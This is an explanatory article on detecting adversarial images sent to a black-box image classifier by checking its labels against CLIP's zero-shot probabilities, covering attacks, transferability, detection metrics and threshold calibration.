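# Detecting adversarial images with CLIP when the classifier's training data is unknown

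## The problem of screening images for a classifier whose training data is missing

Suppose an online marketplace buys an image classifier, which assigns each photograph one label from a fixed list, to keep weapons off its pages. The vendor hosts the model and does not share the model's training images. When the marketplace uploads a photograph, it gets back only a label, such as "bicycle" or "knife". A seller who wants to list a knife can alter the photograph in a way that a moderator would not notice but that makes the classifier label it "spoon". The marketplace wants to catch that photograph before it acts on the label.

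One way to screen images for a classifier (the protected classifier) is to run a second model (the auxiliary model) on the same image and check how much probability it gives to the label that the classifier returned. A low probability suggests that the image may be adversarial. Han, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a detector on this idea in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, where they call the protected classifier the "primal model". They tested it mostly with auxiliary models trained on the same data as the classifier, which isn't possible when that data is missing. But they also tried CLIP, which they call an appealing choice when the training set is unknown. CLIP is a foundation model, which means it was pre-trained on very large and broad data and people use it for many tasks without retraining it. Researchers at OpenAI trained it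 on images and their accompanying texts from the internet, and anyone can download it.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The seller's photograph is an adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. A clean image is one that nobody has altered to cause an error, even if the classifier gets it wrong. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack formally. If c(x) is the label of image x and δ is the change, the attacker looks for a δ such that c(x + δ) ≠ c(x), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget.

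Many attacks apply the budget to each pixel value separately. A colour image usually stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker may change each number by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. With a budget of 1/255, each number can change by at most 1. The result still has to be a valid image, so attacks clip any value that would fall outside the range from 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Other attacks have no limit per value and look for the smallest overall change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

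Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small changes to many pixel values add up, which would explain why 8 levels can matter. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If the average size of a weight is m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 shifts the sum by about 96m. At 224 by 224 pixels, the shift is roughly 4,700m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Neural networks are not plain sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that they behave linearly enough for the argument to apply.

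Their experiments fit the hypothesis and show why a classifier's confidence is a poor warning sign. On handwritten digits, with very large changes allowed (up to a quarter of the brightness range), one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### The attacks that appear in the tests

Eight attacks recur in the work on detectors. All except Triangle Attack and Square use gradients, at least in part. Gradients show how the classifier's loss (its error, as measured in training) changes with each pixel value.

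- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, in one step.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, repeats smaller steps of that kind, usually from a random starting point, and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one.
- AutoAttack combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD, an attack called FAB that looks for minimal changes, and Square, and leaves the user no settings to tune.
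- Carlini-Wagner treats the task as an optimisation problem and searches for the smallest change that still produces a wrong label, with a chosen margin of confidence.
- DeepFool pushes the image step by step towards the nearest decision boundary, the border at which the label changes.
- Square tries out random square-shaped changes and uses the classifier's scores to decide which to keep.
- Triangle Attack needs only the predicted label, and refines the change with the geometry of a triangle between the original image, the current adversarial example and the next one.
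- VNI-FGSM computes its steps on a substitute model that the attacker does have, and uses the variance of earlier gradients to make the result more likely to work on other models.

PGD has become the standard test because of work by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

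The same work made adversarial training a common defence. The vendor generates adversarial examples during training and trains the classifier to label them correctly. This helps, but Mądry and colleagues' hardened network still classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes, Han and colleagues report that even the best hardened models struggle to reach 65% under strong attacks. The marketplace cannot use adversarial training because it has neither the model's weights nor the training images, so it can only screen the images sent to the classifier.

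### What the attacker knows and what the detector can use

Researchers call both attacks and detectors "white-box" or "black-box", but the terms mean different things for each. For an attack, they describe what the attacker knows about the protected classifier. FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool are white-box attacks because they compute gradients, which requires the model's weights. Black-box attacks include Square, which uses the scores the classifier returns; Triangle Attack, which uses the labels; and VNI-FGSM, which uses a substitute model. AutoAttack combines both kinds. For a detector, the terms describe what its operator must have. Han and colleagues call a detector white-box if it needs full knowledge of the protected classifier and black-box if it needs only the classifier's output.

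A black-box detector can face a white-box attack. The marketplace sees only the classifier's labels, but the seller may have obtained a copy of the model. Han and colleagues test this case with PGD, which uses the protected classifier's weights, while their detector gets only the label from the classifier. A seller without a copy can attack a different model instead, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues describe transfer between models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data.

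The difficulty of detection also depends on what the attacker knows about the detector. An attacker who has every weight of the protected classifier may not know that a second model checks the result. Han and colleagues assume such an attacker in their main results. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the detector as well, is a much harder test.

### How CLIP classifies without training for the task

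Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a direction in a shared space. The researchers trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, adjusting both encoders so that each image's embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as its own text's embedding and away from those of the other texts in the batch.

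Nobody had to tell the model about any particular list of classes. To classify an image for a new task, which is what zero-shot classification means, the user takes four steps:

1. Write a short description of every class. Radford and colleagues found "A photo of a {label}." to be a good default, with the class name in place of the bracket.
2. Compute the embedding of the image and of each description.
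3. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and each description. This is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Multiply the similarities by a scaling factor s and convert them into probabilities with the softmax function, p(k) = exp(s · sim(k)) / Σ exp(s · sim(j)), where the sum runs over all classes j.

The scaling strongly affects the probabilities. Suppose the photograph of the knife has similarities of 0.27 with "knife", 0.25 with "spoon" and 0.21 with "bicycle" (invented numbers). Softmax without scaling turns these into 34%, 34% and 32%, which barely distinguishes the three labels. With s = 100, the ceiling that Radford and colleagues imposed during training, they become 88%, 12% and 0.2%.

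Han and colleagues prefer the disagreement score, which is one minus the probability that the auxiliary model gives to the label the protected classifier chose. For this photograph, the score is 0.12 if the vendor's classifier returns "knife" and 0.88 if it returns "spoon".

CLIP makes many mistakes. Radford and colleagues measured 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images, and found the model weak on satellite images, tumours in lymph nodes and German traffic signs. CLIP is also easy to attack. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a PGD attack on CLIP with a budget of only 1/255 cut its accuracy on a set of pet photographs from 87.4% to 1.0%. The proposal to use CLIP as the auxiliary model therefore depends on the attacker having targeted a different model, not on CLIP being robust.

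### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUC

This kind of detector gives each image a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold the operator chooses. In another example with invented scores, five clean photographs have disagreement scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70, and five adversarial ones have scores of 0.40, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99.

With a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags four of the five adversarial examples (a detection rate of 80%) and one of the five clean images (a false alarm rate of 20%). At 0.80, it flags no clean images and the detection rate stays at 80%. At 0.35, it catches all five adversarial examples but still flags the one clean image.

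Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers usually report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate across all thresholds. The AUC equals the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean image. The ten photographs make 25 such pairs. The adversarial example scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.40 and the clean image 0.70, so the AUC is 24/25, or 96%. Chance performance is 50%, and perfect separation is 100%.

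An AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but the marketplace needs a threshold to screen images. Han and colleagues suggest computing the scores of clean images and setting the threshold at a fixed false alarm rate, such as 5%. Five clean images are far too few for this, because each one accounts for 20 percentage points of the false alarm rate. With 200, the operator sets the threshold so that ten of them score above it.

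### What established detectors require

Most older detectors need things that the marketplace does not have. Two of them use the internal layers of the protected classifier. The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how data points spread out around an image in each layer, and trains a separate classifier on the values for clean, noisy and adversarial versions. The Mahalanobis detector, as described in *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025), fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's internal features. It then measures how far a new image lies from that distribution in each layer, and combines the distances with a model trained on clean and adversarial images.

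The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) is closer in approach to the CLIP proposal. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2021) train a second classifier on the protected classifier's training images after applying a wavelet transform, which splits each image into coarse and fine detail. A small network then learns to recognise adversarial examples from the differences between the two classifiers' confidence scores.

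EPS-AD scores images with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and trains a detector on the scores of clean and adversarial images. DiffPure also uses a diffusion model, but to remove the attack from the image. It was designed as a defence, and Han and colleagues turned it into a detector by comparing the protected classifier's predictions before and after the removal. Feature squeezing makes the same comparison but changes the image in ways that take less computation, such as smoothing it or storing it with fewer colour levels.

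| Detector | Training images or similar data | Internal features of the classifier | Adversarial examples for training | Works from predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Clean images and noisy copies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | Clean images sorted by class | Yes | Yes | No |
| SID | The classifier's training images | No | Yes | No |
| EPS-AD | Clean images and a pre-trained diffusion model | No | Yes | No |
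| Feature squeezing | Clean images | No | No | Yes, from confidence scores |
| DiffPure, used as a detector | A pre-trained diffusion model | No | No | Yes, from confidence scores |

The column on adversarial examples omits a further requirement. Making these examples usually means attacking the protected classifier using its weights. Han and colleagues tried to avoid this for SID and EPS-AD by making the training examples against a stand-in of related design, for instance a ResNet101 network where the protected classifier was a ResNet50. They describe that EPS-AD setup as "relatively mild" because the two designs are so similar. The stand-ins had also learned from the same data sets as the protected classifiers, so this method still needs the data even though it doesn't need the weights.

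Feature squeezing is the closest to what the marketplace could use, but it compares confidence scores, and the marketplace gets only a label. The marketplace could check whether the label changes after squeezing, but this is a cruder signal and requires at least one more query to the vendor per photograph. Krakover and colleagues make a similar list of requirements and point out that the information may be missing in practice. Their own detector, which also uses CLIP, needs only the image being checked and 200 clean images.

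### What "unknown training data" may leave available

The phrase "unknown training data" covers different situations. An operator without the training images may still have the class names, predicted labels, confidence scores and clean images from where the classifier is used, or only some of these.

CLIP needs the class names because the descriptions are built from them. If the vendor's service returns only "class 17", nobody can write the description until they find out what class 17 is. Radford and colleagues ran into this problem with two public data sets, one of flowers and one of German traffic signs, which came without the file that links numbers to names. This ruled out zero-shot classification. Names can also mislead, as in ImageNet, where "crane" is the name of both a class for the machine and a class for the bird.

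A vendor may also withhold its list of labels on purpose. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes an attack that uses CLIP and assumes the attacker knows every possible label, and it considers hiding or rewording the labels as a defence. Rewording them, for example by replacing "Airplane" with "Jet-powered aircraft", lowered the attack's success rate by no more than 5%. This is mildly encouraging for a defender who has to guess the vendor's exact wording, although the experiment measured attacks and not detection. Hiding the list altogether hinders these attackers, but it also hinders honest customers.

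A comparison between two models needs at least predicted labels, and the disagreement score needs only the top one. Some services return a probability for every class and others do not, which determines whether feature squeezing and DiffPure can be used as published. Han and colleagues tried three other measures that also use the protected classifier's confidence scores, but chose the disagreement score, which does not use them.

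The marketplace's past uploads give the operator plenty of clean images from the setting where the classifier is used. The operator can use them as calibration images to set the alarm threshold. They don't need labels, because the threshold depends only on their scores. But the operator needs good reason to believe that they are clean, because if sellers have been uploading adversarial examples for months, the high scores of those images will raise the threshold and let later ones through. Calibration images need not resemble the training images, and often they will not, since sellers take snapshots on kitchen tables and the vendor may have trained on studio photographs.

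Han and colleagues tested only the easier cases in this range. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have public class names, and the images to be screened came from the same collections as the protected classifiers' training images. With CLIP as the auxiliary model, they tested screening when only the training images were missing. A marketplace with numbered classes, or with photographs unlike any the vendor used, has a harder problem.

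## Why a pre-trained model might replace one trained on the same data

The case for CLIP as the auxiliary model has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An auxiliary model exposes an attack if it agrees with the protected classifier on clean images and does not give the adversarial example the same wrong label.
2. Such a model normally has to learn from the protected classifier's training data.
3. CLIP can do the same classification task with only the class names.
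4. So CLIP can serve as the auxiliary model when the training data is unknown.

CLIP can compute a probability for every class, but this alone doesn't show that it can replace a model trained on the same data. Only experiments can show whether it will agree with the classifier on clean images and avoid the classifier's mistakes.

Han and colleagues use a vision transformer as their default auxiliary model, which they trained further on CIFAR-10 for the tests on that data set. They list the need for training as a limitation of their method and offer CLIP as a way around it. They concede that "CLIP is not the best-performing auxiliary model in our experiments" but call it "a competitive alternative in such settings". They write in an appendix that foundation models such as CLIP are "readily accessible and require no task-specific training".

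### How detection with two models developed

Researchers were comparing two models to detect adversarial images before CLIP existed. In *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018) trained two classifiers for the same task. On CIFAR-10, these were VGG16 and ResNet50, both convolutional networks. The researchers then trained a support vector machine on the combined class probabilities from both models, using clean and adversarial images. It correctly classified 91% to 93% of images as clean or adversarial for each of four gradient-based attacks. On CIFAR-10, a version trained only on DeepFool examples still reached 91% or 92% on the other attacks.

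Monteiro and colleagues wanted two models with similar accuracy but very different structures. Some earlier detectors had compared variants of a single network, made by randomly switching off parts of it, but Monteiro and colleagues argued that such variants share most of their structure, so similar attacks work on all of them.

Tian and colleagues turned the same requirement into an optimisation problem for their detector, SID. F is the protected classifier and G is the second one, and each outputs one score per class. They looked for the G that minimises the largest value of ‖F(x) − G(x)‖² over all clean images x, while keeping ‖F(x̂) − G(x̂)‖² at least ξ for every adversarial example x̂. They expected a direct solution to overfit, so they approximated it by training G on wavelet-transformed images. In a check on 500 CIFAR-10 images and DeepFool examples, the difference was at most about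 5.95 on clean images and at least about 7.11 on adversarial examples.

The stated reason for the wavelet transform is that networks trained on the same representation of the same data tend to develop similar decision boundaries, including the sharply curved parts where adversarial examples are concentrated. A second model trained on the classifier's data will probably classify clean images correctly and with high confidence, as Han and colleagues explain, but it may also learn the classifier's weaknesses. CLIP's different training could therefore be an advantage and not only a compromise.

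But different training images don't guarantee different weaknesses. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes two simple linear models trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s on different subsets of the data. They ended up with similar weights, and so with similar adversarial examples. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated that adversarial examples fill a continuous space of about 25 dimensions, and that two different models share a significant fraction of it. They also found cases where adversarial examples don't transfer, so finding out whether CLIP shares a given classifier's weaknesses requires measurement.

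### The "Airplane" experiment

Han and colleagues tested four auxiliary models on one CIFAR-10 label, "Airplane". The classifier to be protected was an ordinarily trained VGG19. They took clean images that it had correctly labelled "Airplane", and adversarial examples that it had wrongly labelled "Airplane" after a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. They then measured the probability each auxiliary model assigned to "Airplane" for these images. They repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained VGG19.

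| Auxiliary model | Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Attacks on the ordinary VGG19 | Attacks on the adversarially trained VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | Yes | High | High | Low |
| ResNet34, adversarially trained | Yes | High | Low | Low |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | Yes, after pre-training on ImageNet | High | Low | Low |
| CLIP | None | High, but slightly lower | Low | Low |

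The ordinary ResNet34 failed as an auxiliary model when the attack targeted the ordinary VGG19. If VGG19 classified an altered photograph of a cat as an airplane, ResNet34 tended to do the same, so the detector would have missed the attack. CLIP did not make the same error, though it was not trained on CIFAR-10. The vision transformer tended to give the wrong label the lowest probability of all.

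ResNet34's failure seems to conflict with the results of Monteiro and colleagues, who also paired a VGG network with a ResNet. A difference in attack strength probably explains this. Monteiro and colleagues increased the distortion of each image only until one model made a mistake, which leaves the image just across that model's decision boundary. PGD with a budget of 8/255 keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the resulting image is more likely to cross the other model's boundary too.

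VGG19 was a demanding choice for this experiment. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models in 306 pairs and found that adversarial examples made against VGG16 and VGG19 transferred significantly better than those made against the others. If the same holds on CIFAR-10, it helps explain ResNet34's errors and makes CLIP's result more impressive.

Resizing may explain part of CLIP's usefulness in the same comparison. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, while the version of CLIP that Han and colleagues used takes images of 224 by 224, so the images must be enlarged first. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found that resizing adversarial examples can make them much less likely to transfer, so this step may have weakened the attack. It can't be the whole explanation, since the detector also works on ImageNet, where the protected classifier and CLIP can take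 images of the same size.

A single label is a small test, and it doesn't show why the attack failed to fool CLIP. CLIP differed from VGG19 in architecture, training images and training method all at once. This version of CLIP uses a vision transformer as its image encoder, so it may have resisted the attack for the same reason as the other transformer.

### Why some models share a mistake and others do not

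Researchers usually count an adversarial example as transferred if the second model gives any wrong label, but a detector based on disagreement can still catch the attack if the two models give different wrong labels. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a "same mistake", where both models choose the same wrong class, from a "different mistake". Suppose the vendor's classifier labels the altered photograph of a knife "spoon". The detector can raise an alarm whether CLIP labels it "knife" or "bicycle", because "spoon" gets a low probability in both cases. The attack gets past the detector only if CLIP also labels the photograph "spoon", or at least gives that label a fairly high probability.

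When an attack transfers to a second model, that model usually makes the same mistake as the first. Waseda and colleagues found this to be the most common outcome, although a non-trivial share of the mistakes differed. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports the same tendency on ImageNet, even though its 1,000 classes allow many different errors. The ordinary transfer rate counts both same and different mistakes, so it overstates the danger to the detector, but perhaps not by much.

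Waseda and colleagues attribute both kinds of mistake to non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that people can't interpret. An attack can add the patterns that a classifier associates with spoons without making the knife look more like a spoon to a person. A second model makes the same mistake if it uses those patterns in the same way. This would explain why adversarial training helps, since it penalises a model for relying on patterns that small changes can create or destroy.

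Architecture also affects which patterns a model uses. Instead of sliding small filters over the image, a vision transformer cuts it into patches and learns how much weight to give each patch when processing the others. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) finds that transformers rely less on high-frequency patterns (fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next) and that adversarial examples transfer well between models with similar structures.

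Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured how often adversarial images made against one model also fool another. For each pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, tried three attacks on one model, and reported the highest rate at which the other was fooled. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, 87.2% of the examples made against a ResNet-56 also fooled a ResNet-164, but only 5.3% fooled a large vision transformer. On ImageNet, with twice the budget, 86.7% of the examples made against a ResNet-50 fooled a ResNet-152, and 18.8% fooled the transformer.

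The strongest direct attacks reduced the accuracy of both the transformers and the ResNets to 0%, so the transformers were not more robust in themselves. Transfer was also more common from transformers to ResNets than in the other direction. On ImageNet, 43.7% of the examples made against the large transformer fooled the ResNet-50. Mahmood and colleagues call low transfer between model families a general trend but "not an absolute rule".

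Some of this difference may come from training, because the transformers had learned from a very large image collection before they were trained on CIFAR-10. Mahmood and colleagues also tested Big Transfer models, which are convolutional networks with the same kind of pre-training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images made against one of these models fooled the large transformer, which had similar pre-training, only 5.7% of the time, and the ResNet-56, which had a similar architecture, only 7.0% of the time. A difference in either architecture or pre-training may therefore be enough to make transfer rare.

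A vendor's classifier may well be a vision transformer. If CLIP's image encoder is one too, only the difference in training can keep the same adversarial image from fooling both. Adversarial examples made against one transformer fooled a larger one 88.9% of the time on CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues protected only convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet50, so their results don't cover transformers.

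### Attacks on conventional classifiers rarely fool CLIP

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) report results in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* that help separate the effect of CLIP's training from that of its architecture. They made adversarial examples against a ResNet-152 with a budget of 8/255 and tested other ImageNet classifiers on them. Some were standard models trained on ImageNet's labels, and others were versions of CLIP built on the same types of network, including ResNets. The table gives each model's accuracy on clean images and under the most damaging of the four transferred attacks.

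| Network | Standard model, clean | Standard model, attacked | Loss in points | CLIP, clean | CLIP, attacked | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 47.9% | 28.2 | 59.9% | 51.8% | 8.1 |
| ResNet101 | 76.2% | 44.5% | 31.7 | 62.3% | 54.5% | 7.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 76.3% | 2.4 | 63.4% | 61.0% | 2.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 78.9% | 5.3 | 66.9% | 62.6% | 4.3 |

The ResNet versions of CLIP lost about 8 points, while the standard ResNets lost around 30. CLIP's training therefore seems to protect it substantially even when its architecture resembles that of the model under attack. Standard vision transformers already lost little, and CLIP's training made almost no further difference. Wang and colleagues ran the attacks on a random sample of 1,000 images, so a point or two of these losses may be due to chance.

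Attacks aimed at a different model cause few extra mistakes in CLIP, and this is the measure that matters for detecting them. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) also reports that CLIP strongly resists adversarial images made for other models, although its evidence is indirect and comes from the weak FGSM attack. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is less robust than standard models, and they are right if robustness means accuracy after attacks, including attacks on CLIP directly.

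This protection is weaker when attackers use CLIP as a tool, even if they know nothing about the detector. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a generator of adversarial images trained with guidance from CLIP's features. The generator's images also changed the labels CLIP assigned, with each pixel value moving by at most 10 levels. A seller who downloaded such a generator to attack the vendor's classifier could get past a CLIP-based detector by accident.

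Another danger is that the vendor may have built its classifier on CLIP. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports perturbations that transfer across nine CLIP encoders, on data sets including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack on a CLIP-based classifier could therefore work on the auxiliary model as well. Using a different foundation model might help. Toishi, Maeda and Togo, in the journal *Applied Sciences*, combine an adversarially fine-tuned model with a second, pre-trained one because attacks on one multi-modal foundation model do not necessarily transfer to another. But an operator who doesn't know the vendor's training data often won't know its model either, and so can't tell whether CLIP is different enough.

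### Agreement on clean images

CLIP looks weaker on the other requirement, agreeing with the classifier on unaltered images. In tests by Wang and colleagues, CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 14 to 17 percentage points lower than that of the standard model with the same type of network. For ViT-B/16, the two models therefore gave different labels to at least 17% of the images. Han and colleagues attribute CLIP's weaker detection results to its lower accuracy on clean images, which leads to more false alarms.

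CLIP does better than a standard ImageNet model on images unlike those in ImageNet, but this can also make the two models disagree. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, Wang and colleagues measured 60.5% accuracy for the ResNet50 version of CLIP and 35.1% for the standard ResNet50. CLIP was therefore right and the standard model wrong on at least 25% of these images. An alarm on one of them would count as false because nobody had attacked the classifier, though the marketplace might still want to know that the classifier had made a mistake.

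Because CLIP learned from images together with text, it can also respond to a written word in a photograph as if it were the object. When Wang and colleagues printed the name of a wrong class at eight places on each ImageNet photograph, the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 version fell from 66.9% to 45.6%, while that of the standard ViT-B/16 fell only from 84.2% to 80.1%. Their test was deliberately harsh, but honest sellers often photograph packaging, labels and price tags.

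### Task knowledge without task training

Although CLIP needs no task-specific training, the operator still needs to know every class name, not only the one that the classifier returned. In the earlier example with the knife, CLIP gave "spoon" a probability of 12%, so the attacked photograph had a disagreement score of 0.88. If the operator leaves out "knife" because they don't know the vendor has that class, the probability of "spoon" rises to 98%. The score then falls to 0.02, and the attack goes undetected.

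A class name may also fail to capture what the vendor means by it. Suppose the vendor's "weapon" class includes hunting knives and replica guns but not kitchen knives. A model trained on the vendor's labelled photographs could learn this distinction. CLIP would apply the ordinary meaning of the word, and so would disagree with the classifier on many clean photographs of borderline objects. The operator could write longer descriptions, but only after working out the vendor's rules.

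The exact phrasing around the class names seems to matter less, at least on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues used an automatic search to find words to add to the names, which raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.1 to 2.6 points, depending on the version. The search needed labelled images because it used the classification loss, so an operator without labels could not repeat it, but would not lose much accuracy.

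CLIP needs only class names for tasks like ImageNet, whose classes are mostly everyday objects with established names. This claim is much weaker for classes a company has defined for its own purposes.

### Whether CLIP has already seen the test images

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have been public for well over a decade, and CLIP was trained on images from the internet, so its training data may include some of the test photographs or very similar ones. If so, CLIP would agree with the classifier on these clean images more often than on new ones, and the detector would look better than it is.

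Wang and colleagues looked for such overlap. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, so they used a public collection, YFCC100M, as a stand-in for part of it. They used one of CLIP's image encoders to measure how similar each test image was to those in the collection, and removed the test images that were too similar. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet. It rose on Stylized ImageNet, whose images have artificially altered textures and are unlikely to appear on the web. Searches with Google Images also found very similar or identical copies of ImageNetV2 photographs.

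This is suggestive but not conclusive. The images that Wang and colleagues removed may have been easier, and CLIP's full training set could contain a different amount of overlap. Radford and colleagues analyzed overlap when they introduced CLIP, but Wang and colleagues consider that analysis not rigorous enough because it assumes that the overlapping images are otherwise typical of the test set.

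Overlap is a more serious problem for claims about agreement on clean images than for claims about transfer. In the comparison of standard models with CLIP, familiarity with the photographs could raise CLIP's accuracy both before and after an attack, so it would not easily explain why CLIP's accuracy fell so little. But the false alarm rate depends directly on how well CLIP handles ordinary images where the detector is used. Photographs of spoons and bicycles are common on the web, so the marketplace may find that CLIP does about as well on its uploads as on the benchmarks. A hospital that screens X-rays or a factory that screens close-ups of machine parts has much less reason to expect this. Either can check by running CLIP on its own clean images and measuring how often CLIP gives the classifier's label a high probability.

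## Building the detector, from class names to alarm threshold

To build the detector, the operator needs the classifier's list of labels, a copy of CLIP and a few hundred clean images. Setting it up takes four steps:

1. Obtain every label that the protected classifier can return.
2. Write a description for each label, such as "A photo of a knife."
3. Run CLIP's text encoder on the descriptions and store the embeddings.
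4. Compute disagreement scores for the clean images and choose a threshold from them.

Screening a new image x then takes five:

1. Get the label y from the classifier.
2. Compute CLIP's probability for every class.
3. Read off g_y(x), the probability that CLIP gives to y.
4. Subtract it from one, which gives the disagreement score 1 − g_y(x).
5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

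The text encoder runs only during setup, so each new image needs one pass through CLIP's image encoder and no extra query to the vendor. Radford and colleagues also stored text embeddings for reuse in their tests. Han and colleagues assume that the system rejects an image after an alarm, but the marketplace could also pass it to a moderator.

### A worked example

Suppose the classifier has only three labels: airplane, ship and truck. The table gives invented similarities for three photographs, with CLIP's scaling factor s set to 100.

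| Photograph | Similarity to airplane, ship, truck | CLIP's probabilities | Classifier's label | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, clean | 0.27, 0.22, 0.20 | 99.2%, 0.7%, 0.1% | Airplane | 0.008 |
| Airplane, attacked | 0.27, 0.22, 0.20 | 99.2%, 0.7%, 0.1% | Ship | 0.993 |
| Seaplane on the water, clean | 0.245, 0.255, 0.20 | 26.8%, 72.9%, 0.3% | Airplane | 0.732 |

At this scale, each difference of 0.01 in similarity multiplies the ratio between two probabilities by e, or about 2.7. The airplane's similarity is 0.05 higher than the ship's, so its probability is e⁵, or about 148, times as high. The example assumes that the attack on the classifier left CLIP's similarities unchanged, but a real attack would shift them a little.

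The seaplane would cause a false alarm at a threshold of 0.5. The classifier labels it correctly and nobody has altered the photograph, but CLIP scores "ship" slightly higher than the correct class. A detector of this kind can distinguish an attack from an ordinary disagreement between the two models only by the size of the disagreement.

The scores depend on the number of classes as well as the scaling factor. If the list had 1,000 classes and the other 999 all had a similarity of 0.22, CLIP would give "airplane" only 13%, and the clean photograph would score 0.87. A threshold chosen for one label list or scaling factor therefore won't work for another. Most users keep s at 100. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the typical setting as a "temperature" of 0.01, which is equivalent because dividing by 0.01 is the same as multiplying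 by 100.

### Four ways to measure disagreement

Han and colleagues compared the disagreement score, 1 − g_y(x), with three alternatives that also use the classifier's confidence scores. Here f_i(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to class i, and g_i(x) is the probability that the auxiliary model assigns to the same class.

- The confidence gap is f_y(x) − g_y(x).
- The top-three difference adds up |f_i(x) − g_i(x)| over the three classes that the classifier considers most likely.
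- The full difference adds up |f_i(x) − g_i(x)| over all classes.

Han and colleagues took the idea of adding up absolute differences from *Feature Squeezing* (2017). They tested all four scores on CIFAR-10, with a vision transformer as the auxiliary model, and averaged the AUC over ten attack settings.

| Score | Needs from the classifier | AUC, ordinary classifier | AUC, adversarially trained classifier |
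|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement score | Label | 99.29% | 99.30% |
| Confidence gap | Label and its confidence | 98.58% | 96.74% |
| Top-three difference | Three highest confidences | 98.75% | 77.76% |
| Full difference | All confidences | 98.96% | 78.94% |

The choice hardly matters with an ordinary classifier, but the top-three and full differences do much worse with an adversarially trained one. Han and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes a classifier less confident about all images. Its probabilities then differ more from the auxiliary model's on clean images and less on adversarial ones, especially when the attack is weak and the wrong label is only slightly more probable than the next.

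Suppose such a classifier gives a clean photograph of an airplane 40% for airplane, 32% for ship and 28% for truck, and gives an attacked one 44% for airplane, 45% for ship and 11% for truck. The auxiliary model gives both photographs the probabilities of the clean airplane in the earlier example. The full difference is 1.18 for the clean photograph and 1.10 for the attacked one, so the clean one looks more suspicious. The disagreement score is 0.008 for the clean photograph and 0.993 for the attacked one.

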